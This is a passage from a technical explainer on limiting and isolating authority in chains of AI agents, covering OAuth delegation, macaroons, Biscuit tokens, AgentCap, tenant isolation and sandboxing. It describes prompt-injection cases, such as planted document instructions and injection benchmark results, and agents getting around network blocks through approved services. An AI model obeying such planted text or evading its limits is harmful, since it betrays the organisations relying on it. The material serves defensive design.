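Parts of the draft still need work. The scope field is optional, and in the simplest permitted version the purchasing system would see only the final scope. Yet Liu and colleagues require it to confirm that no hop had a wider scope than the one before. Their rule for checking that the hops join up is also wrong as written, and their own two-hop example would fail it. If record 0 is the newest, the rule requires the giver in record *i* to match the receiver in record *i* − 1. It should require

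receiver(*i*) = giver(*i* − 1),

so that whoever received the authority at one hop gave it at the next.

Each record also adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, by the draft's estimate, so a chain of five hops, the recommended maximum, can add as much as 5 kilobytes. Tokens usually travel in header data, which many web systems limit to about 8 kilobytes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the server could keep the chain and put only a reference to it in the token.

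Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, address the missing tie between hops. The server would create an identifier when a workflow starts and keep it through every exchange. The draft then defines six profiles, or sets of rules, which combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure:

| | Evidence from the server only ("declared") | Evidence from the server and the actors ("verified") |
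|---|---|---|
| Recipient sees the whole chain | Declared full | Verified full |
| Recipient sees a selection, or nothing | Declared subset | Verified subset |
| Recipient sees the current actor only | Declared actor-only | Verified actor-only |

Under a declared profile, a verifier must trust the authorization server's record of the chain. Under a verified profile, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, and the token includes a cumulative commitment, which is a short code computed from the latest step and those before it. If a server joined pieces of two workflows or dropped a step, the codes should no longer match. An auditor can check this only if someone has kept the signed proofs.

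The receiver of a job can also sign an optional acknowledgment that it accepted responsibility for the hop. If the hospital required acknowledgments, a payments agent that had never accepted Dana's job could point to the missing signature. But an agent joins the chain only when it uses the authority to call another service, so an agent that receives Dana's token and only reads its contents does not appear in the chain.

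The levels of disclosure exist because a chain can reveal more than its recipients should know. The hospital might not want its supplier to learn which internal agents handled an order. In the examples Prasad and colleagues give, a bank's wire payments show only the current actor, a confidential merger review shows a selection of actors, and an emergency change to critical infrastructure shows the whole chain. But hiding the path can prevent a service from refusing orders that passed through a faulty laptop agent, because the service doesn't receive that agent's name.

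An actor's name can be ambiguous. "Laptop-agent" identifies one program at Dana's hospital and perhaps a different one at its rival. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would require each `act` claim to state which system's naming scheme the actor's name belongs to, and recommends adding the actor's type, such as "ai_agent" or "service". A service with stricter rules for AI agents could then recognise one even when the request comes from another organisation.

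McGuinness also requires a server to reject a request if the chain is longer than the server can handle, rather than shorten the chain. This prevents one kind of accidental omission. The profile does not detect deliberate falsehoods because it adds no independent proof of the earlier hops, so a verifier must still trust the issuing server to have checked them. The profile also does not settle whether a particular agent may act for a particular user, which McGuinness leaves to local policy and agreements between organisations.

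The same profile extends to Transaction Tokens, a separate proposal for calls between services inside one trust domain. In McGuinness's example, an agent books a trip for a traveller, Alice. The travel company's booking tool receives an access token from the agent and exchanges it at a Transaction Token Service for a token to use with the company's inventory system. Alice remains the subject, and the booking tool becomes the current actor. The hospital's purchasing system could do the same before calling the budget system. The budget system would then have to trust the hospital's token service. That is reasonable inside one organisation, but it offers no protection if the token service is compromised.

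| Record | What it adds | Whom a verifier must trust about earlier hops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` claims (Jones and colleagues) | Names of the actors, in order | The issuing server and any earlier issuers | Published IETF standard, at the "Proposed Standard" level |
| `delegation_chain` (Liu and colleagues) | A signed record of each hop, with optional limits | The server, or the server and the agents' keys if the agents sign | Individual draft, first version; expires 8 December 2026 |
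| Declared profiles (Prasad and colleagues) | A workflow identifier and control over disclosure | The server | Individual draft, second version; expires 17 December 2026 |
| Verified profiles (Prasad and colleagues) | The same, plus signed steps and a cumulative commitment | The server, with the actors' signatures as a check | Same draft |
| OAuth Actor Profile (McGuinness) | A naming scheme and type for each actor | The server | Individual draft, first version; expires 1 November 2026 |
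| Transaction Tokens | A token for calls inside one domain | The domain's token service | IETF working-group draft as of April 2026 |

An organisation can check its own chains without waiting for any of these drafts. The splicing write-up recommends keeping a separate record of every delegation and comparing incoming tokens with it. The hospital's authorization server handles each exchange up to the purchasing system, so it could log who asked for what and refuse to extend a chain that does not match the log. The log would also preserve the €5,000 limit, which is missing from the nested names. The supplier could check an order against the log only if the hospital gave it access.

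## How can each agent be given less authority than the one before?

A complete record of a chain can show that a grant became broader at some step, but only afterwards. Preventing this requires an exact rule for what counts as narrower and a component that applies the rule before anyone can use the grant.

### The attenuation rule

Call the grant an agent holds the parent, and a grant it makes to another agent the child. Both have five parts: a set of permitted actions *A*, a set of resources *R*, a spending limit *b*, an expiry time *e* and a remaining depth *d*, which is the number of further hops allowed. With a prime marking the child's values, the child is a valid attenuation when

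*A*′ ⊆ *A*, *R*′ ⊆ *R*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

A child grant may include only actions and resources that its parent grant includes. It may not allow more spending or last longer than the parent, and it must allow fewer further hops, so no chain can go on indefinitely. If every grant stays within the one before it, no later grant can exceed the original one.

Suppose Dana allows two further hops, and the agents hand over the job at 14:00 and 14:10:

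| Hop | Actions | Resources | Spending limit | Expiry | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana to laptop agent | Place order, read address | Gloves, delivery address | €5,000 | 17:00 | 2 |
| Laptop agent to sourcing agent | Place order, read address | Gloves, delivery address | €3,000 | 14:30 | 1 |
| Sourcing agent to supplier's ordering agent | Read address | Delivery address | €0 | 14:20 | 0 |

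Every row fits within the one above it, but only because the first row includes the address. If Dana's grant covered only placing glove orders, the last hop would break the rule, since the supplier's agent would be allowed to read an address that Dana never authorised anyone to read. The table omits the right to ship gloves because the supplier already has it.

Only the depth has to shrink, so an agent could pass on all its actions and its whole budget and still satisfy the rule. The rule stops authority from growing, but someone still has to judge how much authority the task needs. Here, the laptop agent has to work out that €3,000 is enough.

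### Narrowing by the authorization server

The most direct way to enforce the rule is to have the authorization server check it at every token exchange. The server compares the limits the laptop agent requests for the sourcing agent with the laptop agent's own grant, and either refuses a wider request or narrows it to fit that grant. The purchasing system then has to check only the server's signature and the final limits.

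The server can compare only what the grants state clearly. An ordinary OAuth scope is a string of text such as "order-gloves-once-max-3000", and a server has to know in advance that the last four characters are an amount of money. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a standard alternative, a parameter called `authorization_details` that describes a permission in separate fields. An example in the IETF text covers a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A". It gives the merchant's account number and lets the client start the payment, check its status or cancel it. A simplified version for the gloves, with invented field names for the product and the limits, might be:

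```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supply_order",
  "actions": ["place_order"],
  "locations": ["purchasing-system"],
  "product": "nitrile gloves",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "3000.00" },
  "max_orders": 1
}]
```

A server can now compare 3,000 with 5,000 as numbers. The standard provides the format, but the server's operator must still write the comparison.

This method fits the login systems that organisations already have, but every hop needs a working connection to the server. A sourcing agent that needs five helpers for ten seconds each has to make five requests. A compromised server can also issue tokens with any scope.

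### Narrowing by the holder

An agent can also narrow its own token without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can restrict further before passing it on. An intermediary therefore doesn't have to relay every request or ask the service for a new credential each time. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions (called "caveats") and a short code that protects the list.

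The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a fixed-length value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work back from the value to the key. Suppose the hospital's purchasing system has a root key *K* that no one else knows. To make Dana's macaroon, it starts with the identifier and then uses each result as the key for the next restriction:

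- *S*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *S*₁ = HMAC(*S*₀, "product = gloves")
- *S*₂ = HMAC(*S*₁, "total ≤ €5,000")
- *S*₃ = HMAC(*S*₂, "time < 17:00")

The laptop agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions and *S*₃, but none of the earlier values. To narrow the macaroon for the sourcing agent, it continues the calculation:

- *S*₄ = HMAC(*S*₃, "total ≤ €3,000")
- *S*₅ = HMAC(*S*₄, "time < 14:30")

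It then sends the identifier, all five restrictions and *S*₅. When an order arrives, the purchasing system repeats the calculation from *K*. If the result matches *S*₅, nobody has altered the list, and the system then checks that the order meets every restriction.

The sourcing agent can add a sixth restriction in the same way, because it has *S*₅. To remove "time < 14:30" it would need *S*₄, which it cannot get from *S*₅ without inverting HMAC. It also cannot remove a restriction from the middle of the list, since that changes every later value. It can add "total ≤ €8,000", but this doesn't raise the limit because the €3,000 restriction still applies. The service doesn't need to compare a child with its parent, because it enforces all the restrictions together and the narrowest therefore always applies. Madden's (2024) slides on using macaroons with OAuth describe the same result for time,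 where the token expires at the earliest of its original expiry and any added later.

This protection depends on the laptop agent keeping its own copy secret. Anyone who obtains *S*₃ and the first three restrictions can spend up to €5,000 until 17:00, regardless of any restrictions the laptop agent added for others.

Another kind of restriction, the third-party caveat, requires the holder to present fresh proof from a different service. Birgisson and colleagues consider it their main innovation. Dana's macaroon could require proof that her manager had approved the order, and the purchasing system would not need any information about how the approval system works.

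The weakness of macaroons is that a service needs the root key to verify one, and the same key lets it create new macaroons with any limits. If the hospital shared *K* so that the supplier could check the sourcing agent's macaroon, the supplier could create one for itself with fewer limits. Madden raises the more practical objections that macaroons have no standard and that the library developers treat as one is "quirky".

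Biscuit, a newer token format, keeps the idea of narrowing without contacting the issuer but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A private key creates a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot create another. The token is a list of blocks, each with its own restrictions:

1. The issuer creates a throwaway key pair. With its root private key, it signs the first block together with the throwaway public key, and it puts the throwaway private key in the token.
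2. To narrow the token, the laptop agent creates another throwaway pair. It signs its own block and the new public key with the private key it found in the token.
3. It deletes the old private key and sends on the longer token with the new one.

A service starts from the issuer's public key and checks each signature in turn. The sourcing agent cannot remove the laptop agent's block, because it would need the deleted private key to make the shorter token valid. The supplier can verify the whole token but cannot forge one. An agent can also seal a Biscuit so that no later holder can narrow it.

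*Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), from Clever Cloud, the company behind the format, also explains why Biscuit changed the way restrictions are written. A macaroon's caveat is basically a string of bytes, so each developer has to invent a way to express and test conditions in it. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a small logic language, so that services share at least a grammar for their rules. The throwaway keys prove that someone who held the token added a restriction, but they don't identify who did.

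### A central graph of delegations

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) keeps the limits in a central database, rather than in the token itself as Macaroons and Biscuits do. The framework, developed at a Huawei research centre, represents permissions and delegations as links in a graph. For example, Alice has permission to view a project folder and delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a reading agent. OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, checks each request by following these links.

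When the reading agent tries to open a document, the system looks for a path of delegations that leads to it from a person who may view the document. It also looks for an active session, meaning a running instance of the agent, in the part of the organisation the document belongs to. For a document *o*, the principals with access are

Allowed(*o*) = People(*o*) ∪ (InScope(*o*) ∩ Delegates(*o*)),

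where Delegates(*o*) contains every agent that those people have authorised directly or through other agents. Links can have conditions such as an expiry time, and the system ignores any link whose condition no longer holds.

Ibrahim and Li prove that adding agents to an existing permission system this way leaves every human's permissions unchanged. They also prove that an agent gets access only if some person has the same permission, a valid path connects that person and the agent, and the agent has a session in the right scope. An agent therefore can't have any permission that the person at the top of its chain lacks.

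The proof does not establish that each agent has less authority than the one before. In the core model, a delegation link names the two parties but no particular permission, so a limit such as "reading only" must come from a condition or a separate scope. The paper's main security example depends on such a limit. In it, a malicious document contains an instruction for the reading agent to deploy the project's code, and the system blocks the deployment because that agent's delegation covers only reading. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of attenuation to future work.

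They tested 13 invented workplaces with up to 1,200 users. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every workplace, but in the largest, the mean was about 2.2 times the mean without agents. The design assumes a single central trust domain in which a checkpoint intercepts every action. The hospital's own systems could meet that assumption, but the supplier is outside them.

### AIP and AgentCap

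*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) sets out the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses Biscuit for chains of agents. The user's system signs an opening block with the widest permissions. Each agent that passes on the job adds a block with the recipient's name, narrower limits and a reason. In Prakash's example, the opening block allows web searches and email with a budget of $5. The first agent delegates only the searches, with a budget of $1, for research on climate policy. A chain can have at most three delegations by default. An agent can give a short-lived helper a new key pair as its identity, so nobody has to register the helper.

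Prakash ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JSON Web Tokens stopped 400. They missed the other two kinds, passing the job on too many times and leaving the reason blank, because they have no field for either. Prakash did not test an OAuth server that applies its own limits at each hop, but names that comparison as a next step. The attacks were fixed scripts on a single machine, so the results show that the software follows its own rules, but not that it can withstand an inventive attacker. An agent can also satisfy the requirement to give a reason with any text, even a lie.

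In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took about 2.7 seconds. Each hop adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, less than the 500 to 1,000 bytes that Liu and colleagues estimate for their signed records.

Signatures protect the blocks against changes, but the service that receives the token still has to evaluate the limits, and Prakash concedes that the protocol cannot force it to. The ban on wider scopes is therefore only partly the cryptographic guarantee that Prakash calls it. Many services may check nothing. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found that all of about 2,000 Model Context Protocol servers lacked authentication.

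*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits each agent's authority by putting a gateway in front of the tools. The agent proposes each tool call and declares its purpose. If the policy allows the call, the agent receives a signed token for one action on one resource, and the gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

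An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session, under a stricter version of the attenuation rule. The child token must have the same action and resource as its parent. Its lifetime and call budget can't exceed the parent's, and its depth must be lower. The gateway then checks every hop back to the original token.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two public collections of tasks in which planted text tries to misdirect an agent:

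| Tasks and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Fall in attack-free tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The reductions are large, but they are weak evidence about attenuation. The tasks test whether an agent obeys planted text, and AgentCap's policies include other defences against that, such as rejecting a payment if the recipient's name came only from an untrusted source. The researchers wrote the policies themselves from the collections' tool and task descriptions. They froze the policies before testing, but a company whose staff make unexpected requests might see more refusals. Each figure comes from a single run. In a separate,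 much smaller test of delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated grant or reuse it in an unrelated session.

### When two valid grants add up to too much

Suppose the laptop agent wants two sourcing agents to look for gloves and gives each a €3,000 grant. Each grant is within the laptop agent's own €5,000 limit, so every hop satisfies the attenuation rule, but together the two agents can spend €6,000.

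The rule fails here because it compares a child with its parent and ignores the parent's other children. For time this does no harm, since both agents can work until 14:30 without using up each other's minutes. Money runs out when someone spends it, so it needs a further condition. If the parent gives its children budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₙ and spends *s* itself, then

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ + *s* ≤ *b*.

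With two grants of €3,000, the left side is at least €6,000 and the right side is €5,000.

A macaroon or a Biscuit cannot enforce this condition alone, because its holder can make any number of narrower copies without telling anyone. AIP doesn't enforce it either. Prakash defines a budget as a ceiling for one token and leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents. Suresh and Gao's formal rule also applies to only one child at a time. An authorization server that issues every token can enforce the condition more easily, but it has to keep a tally of what it has already granted. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation often branches and merges, and they list limits on combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

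One remedy is to split the budget. If each sourcing agent gets €2,500, the two don't need to coordinate, and the total stays within €5,000 even if both lose contact with the hospital. But if the best offer costs €2,800, neither agent can accept it, even though Dana has approved more than that. Moving €300 from one agent to the other would take two new grants, and the old €2,500 grant held by the agent giving up the money would have to stop working first. Splitting also relies on whoever divides the money to do it correctly. A laptop agent that misread its instructions, or followed someone else's, could hand out €2,500 three times.

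The alternative is a shared counter. Both grants refer to one balance of €5,000, which the purchasing system keeps. If the first agent places an order for €2,800, the balance falls to €2,200, and the system refuses an order for €2,700 from the second. No money is reserved for an agent that doesn't need it, and the laptop agent cannot raise the total by making more grants. However, nobody can order anything while the counter is out of service.

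A counter must also handle orders that arrive together. If both agents order €3,000 worth of gloves at the same moment, and the system checks both orders against the €5,000 balance before subtracting either, both go through. The system therefore has to check and subtract in a single step, one order at a time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that the guarantee offered by Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks budgets and past actions, also assumes that the system decides on requests one by one. An agent that never receives a confirmation may repeat its order and pay twice, unless each order has its own number so the system can recognise the repeat. Even a limit of one order requires the system to record that the token has been used, since the token would otherwise work again.

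For Dana's gloves, the counter is better because every order already passes through the purchasing system. Splitting would be safer if the two agents bought from shops that reported their sales to the hospital only in the evening. Macaroons could combine the two approaches. The laptop agent could narrow them on its own, and a third-party caveat would require fresh proof from the budget system that the money is still available.

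### Scopes with different names

The attenuation rule works only if a program can check whether one scope lies within another. For amounts and times, the program can compare the numbers, as long as both sides define them the same way. For example, a limit of €3,000 before tax allows more spending than a limit of €3,000 including tax and delivery.

Actions and resources have no natural order. Suppose the hospital has a permission called `purchase.submit` and the procurement platform has one called `orders.write`. The platform's permission might allow an agent only to place new orders, or also to change and cancel other people's orders. A program that compares the two names can determine that they differ, but not which permission grants more authority.

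Ibrahim and Li conclude that attenuation needs an ordering of scopes and that each field must supply its own. Someone at the hospital must write down that nitrile gloves count as medical supplies and whether `orders.write` falls within `purchase.submit`. That person in effect decides what the agents may do. The list also goes out of date when the platform adds a feature to an existing permission without changing its name.

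Structured requests help only partly. The Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, June 2026) observes that the Rich Authorization Requests standard provides no way to publish a description of each type of permission, so developers depend on separate agreements. The draft would let programs look up these descriptions and let a server tell them how to correct a request that lacks necessary details. Even then, two services could publish clear descriptions that use the same word for different actions.

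AgentCap avoids the comparison by requiring the child's action and resource to be identical to the parent's, which works only when both agents use the same list of tools. With macaroons, a single service interprets all the restrictions, and it must refuse a request if it doesn't recognise one of them. If it skipped unfamiliar restrictions, a limit the laptop agent wrote in the hospital's vocabulary would have no effect on the platform.

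Some researchers use a language model to match scopes to the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called CAPMAS, which chooses scopes by comparing their meaning with the task, then issues macaroons so that no later agent can widen them. The cryptography protects the model's choice even if it is wrong. If the model picks `orders.write` for the gloves, and that permission also covers cancelling other departments' orders, every later grant can include the power to cancel them without breaking the attenuation rule.

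## How are devices, tenants and organisations kept apart?

Attenuation limits the access an agent receives through a chain, but an agent may be able to reach data without any grant. The rival hospital's agents run on the same procurement platform as Dana's sourcing agent, and narrowing scopes does not keep them from seeing her hospital's prices. Keeping them out requires isolation in programs' identities and tokens, the data they query and the machines they run on.

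### Identity: which program is asking?

A service can't keep two agents apart unless it can distinguish between them, and many organisations make that impossible. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret codes that work for anyone who has them.

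Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) the most mature alternative. This open standard gives each running program an identity that includes its trust domain. The sourcing agent's identity might be:

```
spiffe://hospital/procurement/sourcing-agent
```

Here "hospital" is the trust domain, and the hospital's administrators choose the rest. The program proves its identity with a document, usually a certificate, signed by its trust domain. A service that receives the certificate reads the trust domain's name and checks the signature against that domain's public keys, which the service holds in a file called a bundle. If the service has no bundle for that domain, SPIFFE requires it to treat the program as untrusted. Trust domains are therefore separate until administrators connect them.

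Signing keys separate trust domains more than names do. SPIFFE has no central register of names, so the rival could also call its trust domain "hospital". Dana's hospital would still reject the rival's certificates, because they are signed with the wrong keys. The SPIFFE project therefore advises against using one signing key for several trust domains. If the platform signed both hospitals' identities with the same key, a service that checked only the signature would accept both Dana's agent and the rival's.

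The signing authority also has to know which program it is certifying. SPIRE, a widely used implementation of the standard, can establish this without first giving the program a password. The process, called attestation, relies on a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the steps:

1. The helper proves which machine it is on, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider, and the SPIRE server verifies the proof.
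2. The server gives the helper a list of identities for programs on that machine, with the properties each program must have.
3. When the sourcing agent asks for its identity, the helper asks the operating system about the program making the request, including its user account and file location.
4. If those properties match an entry on the list, the helper hands over the corresponding identity.

A program that merely claims to be the sourcing agent gets no credentials. The credentials also expire quickly, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one. According to Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default and its tokens last five minutes.

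Attestation authenticates "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues write, and this limit matters especially for AI agents. If the sourcing agent picks up an instruction planted in a seller's catalogue page, its account and file location stay the same, so it keeps receiving valid credentials.

### Tokens: where do they work, and for whom?

If the platform issues the tokens for all its tenants, its signature can't keep one hospital's token from working at the other, but the token's audience can. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, define a way for a program to tell the authorization server where it intends to use a token. The server can then write that destination into the token. For services with many tenants, the standard recommends a destination specific enough to identify the tenant. The sourcing agent's token might contain:

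```
"aud": "platform/hospital/orders"
```

If someone presents this token to the rival's order service, the service compares the token's audience with its own name, `platform/rival/orders`, and refuses the request because the two don't match. If the audience were just `platform`, both services would accept the token, and only a later check on the data could protect the rival's orders.

OAuth lets a program request a token without naming the service it is for, and it recommends but does not require that the authorization server restrict the token's audience. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) requires programs to name the destination and tool servers to check that each token was issued for them. It also forbids a server from passing a token it receives on to another service. Campbell and colleagues also discourage tokens with several audiences, because any service that receives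 such a token can use it at the others.

An audience does not stop a thief from using a token where it belongs, as the Drift thief did. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, address this by tying the token to a cryptographic key:

1. The sourcing agent creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a proof signed with the private key.
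2. The authorization server links the token to the public key, for example by putting a fingerprint of the key in the token.
3. For every request, the agent signs a new proof that covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The purchasing system checks the proof and confirms that its key matches the one linked to the token.

Someone who copies the token from a log cannot sign the proof in step 3. But the proof does not cover the content of the request, so it cannot show whether the agent ordered 20 boxes or 200. The encrypted connection has to protect the order from changes in transit.

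Audience restriction and DPoP protect against different misuse:

| Attempted misuse | Does an audience that names the tenant stop it? | Does DPoP stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sourcing agent presents its own token at the rival's tenant | Yes | No, because the agent has the right key |
| A thief copies the token and uses it at the hospital's purchasing system | No | Yes |
| A service that receives the token tries to use it at another service | Yes | Yes |
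| Hostile code inside the sourcing agent uses its token and key | No, if the request goes to the right tenant | No |

Fett and colleagues acknowledge that hostile code can request signatures while the program is online, even if a security chip prevents anyone from copying the key. The code can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere, unless the server requires each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the server recently supplied. An attacker can misuse the key through prompt injection without any hostile code, because the agent signs the requests it has been tricked into making.

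### Data: a tenant check everywhere

Once a service accepts a token, it still has to find the right tenant's data. In a shared database, each record needs a tenant label, and every query has to filter by it. The service should take the label from the verified token. If the agent supplies the label instead, a planted instruction could change it from "hospital" to "rival". The same rules apply to stored files. A second check inside the database can catch a forgotten filter, and might have helped Asana.

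Agents also use search indexes that find passages by meaning, and these need the same check. *The API Authorization Hierarchy of Needs*, from the authorization software vendor Auth0, describes an agent that answers questions from an index covering every project in a company. Without a filter, its answers will include material from projects the user isn't allowed to see. The two hospitals' glove contracts are similar in meaning, so an unfiltered search for glove prices would probably return both.

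Auth0 suggests filtering by the user's permissions before or after the search. If the service filters afterwards and the rival's documents fill eight of the ten results, the sourcing agent gets only two. Filtering first avoids this and keeps the rival's text out of the results.

An agent's stored memory is easier to overlook. Many agents save notes for later jobs, and a note such as "the hospital pays €4.10 a box" is as sensitive as the contract it came from. The service should label each note with the tenant, and often with the user or task, when the agent saves it, and filter by that label whenever an agent searches the memory. If the model chose the label, the separation would depend on the component that an attacker can most easily mislead.

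The alternative to labelling everything is to give each tenant separate infrastructure:

| Arrangement | What a missed tenant check could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One database and index, with a tenant label on every item | Other tenants' data | Every query and memory search needs a correct check |
| One application, with a separate database and index for each tenant | Another tenant's data, if the application opens the wrong database | More databases to run and update |
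| Separate applications, databases and signing keys | Only the same tenant's data, unless some connection or administrator account is shared | Duplicate systems and unused capacity |

A platform can combine these arrangements. It could share the public glove catalogue among all tenants and keep each hospital's contracts in a separate database. But separate databases do not keep the contracts apart if one agent has permission to read more than one hospital's database.

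### Execution: limiting what the program can reach

An agent that can run code may be able to bypass an application's checks, so the machine has to impose limits too. The weakest common separation is between processes, which are running programs. The operating system keeps each process's memory apart, but processes under the same user account can usually open the same files. A container gives a program its own restricted view of the files and network. Containers on the same machine still share the core of the operating system, and a flaw in that core could let a program escape its container. A virtual machine runs its own operating system instead. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly enough for a service to create one for each session.

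Network limits restrict where a program can send data. The sourcing agent needs to reach the language model, the hospital's systems and approved suppliers. If the network blocks everything else, a planted instruction can't make the agent send a contract to an unknown address. But an agent can sometimes get around the block through an approved service, as agents did when they used OpenAI's package service to send internet requests, so the operator also has to restrict what approved services will do for the agent.

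### Agents on laptops and phones

Because the laptop agent runs under Dana's account, it may be able to use her documents, logged-in browser sessions and saved passwords, none of which it needs to order gloves. NIST notes that local agents make it hard for an organisation to keep a central register of agents and their identities. Local agents also make people more likely to save long-lived credentials in local files, and configuration files and logs often contain such credentials unencrypted.

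NIST expects people to keep using local agents even if cloud services offer better protection, and recommends two ways to contain them. One is a hardened harness. The harness is the ordinary software around a language model that gives it text and runs the tools it calls, so it can restrict those tools before the agent starts. The other is a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where the agent can run code and commands but reach only a limited part of the machine. For Dana's agent, these measures could mean:

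- The container holds one folder for the glove order and gives no access to her other files or her browser.
- It can connect only to the language model, the hospital's login system and the procurement platform.
- The harness keeps the access token and its key outside the container and adds them only to requests it allows.
- Neither this agent nor any other on the laptop can change the harness's settings.

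The first restriction would stop the agent from finding Dana's passwords in a forgotten file. The third would stop it from copying its token to someone else, though it could still misuse the token in an allowed request. These protections weaken if Dana gives the agent access to more of the laptop for convenience. If the agent needs last year's order from her mailbox, for instance, a tool that retrieves only that order is safer than access to all her mail.

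Asking Dana to approve each new access is a weak substitute. NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking. An agent can also ask for her password when it requests more information, and could then use it to impersonate her.

A hospital can require these settings on laptops it manages, but a shop has little control over an agent on a customer's own phone. The shop may not even know the agent is there if it logs in with the customer's password. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for login methods, is exploring credentials for agents that would be linked to their users, but the work is at an early stage.

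### When one model holds material from two domains

Permission checks usually apply to one action at a time. A language model can carry information from one permitted action to another through its context, the text available to it when it produces an answer. The sourcing agent is allowed to read the hospital's current glove contract and to write to the supplier. If it writes "we currently pay €4.10 a box", the price leaves the hospital's trust domain even though every permission check passed.

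Auth0 gives an example within one company. A user asks an agent for a summary, and the agent reads tickets from a restricted project and posts the summary in a new ticket that the whole company can see. The user may have permission both to read the restricted tickets and to create the company-wide one, so separate checks on reading and writing would both pass.

An ordinary program copies only the fields its code specifies, but a model can combine and reword anything in its context. For example, a filter that searches for "€4.10" would miss "a little over four euros".

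Stored memory allows the same leak days later. Suppose the supplier's ordering agent serves both hospitals and keeps one memory for all its customers. On Monday it notes that Dana's hospital accepted a 6% price rise, and on Tuesday it uses that note to set a price for the rival. The agent has permission to read its memory and send quotes to its customers. The microVMs and network limits described above would not prevent this, because the agent never leaves its sandbox or contacts an unapproved address.

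The safest approach is to keep material from different domains out of the same context. The supplier can start a new session for each hospital and give each one a separate memory. This is harder for Dana's sourcing agent, which has to compare the supplier's offers with the hospital's budget. One solution is to let the agent choose an offer but not write to the supplier. An ordinary program would instead send the supplier a form with only the product, quantity and delivery address. A compromised agent could still signal something through the quantity, but it couldn't state the budget directly. For tasks that can't be divided like this, a system can try to track where information came from as the agent uses it.

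### Where two platforms draw their boundaries

Microsoft and Amazon sell services that provide some of this separation. Microsoft's controls mainly cover identities and tokens, while Amazon's sessions separate running programs. Their documentation describes how the services should work but does not show that the separation withstands attack.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, now generally available, gives AI agents their own identities in Entra, Microsoft's login service for organisations. Each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. A vendor can offer the same blueprint to many customers, but each customer's tenant gets its own agent identities, and Microsoft issues them tokens only for that tenant. If the procurement platform used it, the two hospitals' sourcing agents could share a blueprint, but neither could obtain a token for the other's tenant.

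The agent identities have no credentials of their own, so the blueprint uses its credentials to obtain tokens for them. Microsoft lets an administrator block all of a blueprint's agents by disabling the blueprint. But keeping the credentials in the blueprint also concentrates the risk. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) describes them as part of the blueprint's global configuration. A thief who stole them from a vendor might therefore be able to act as the vendor's agents at many customers, within the permissions each customer had granted. The effect would resemble that of the Drift theft.

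Administrators can use Entra's Conditional Access rules to control when an agent gets a token. When an agent acts for a user, Microsoft applies the rules that target users and groups, not those that target agent identities. A hospital rule aimed only at agents would therefore not apply when the laptop agent acts for Dana. According to a Microsoft Tech Community post from before the general release, Conditional Access also doesn't cover a blueprint's token requests when it creates agent identities, or intermediate token exchanges. According to Microsoft's current documentation, however, it does evaluate the exchange an agent makes on a user's behalf.

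Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's services, logs agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users. Microsoft tells administrators to combine these logs with sign-in records to find out which entries came from agents. Entra controls only the identities and tokens, so the procurement platform has to separate the hospitals' records, search results and agent memories itself.

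Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, separates user sessions from one another. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each session gets its own microVM with separate computing resources, memory and files. When the session ends, AWS shuts down the microVM and clears its memory. AWS's *Session management* describes the same arrangement for tools such as a web browser, but says browser session data is kept for 30 days, so some data may remain after the microVM shuts down.

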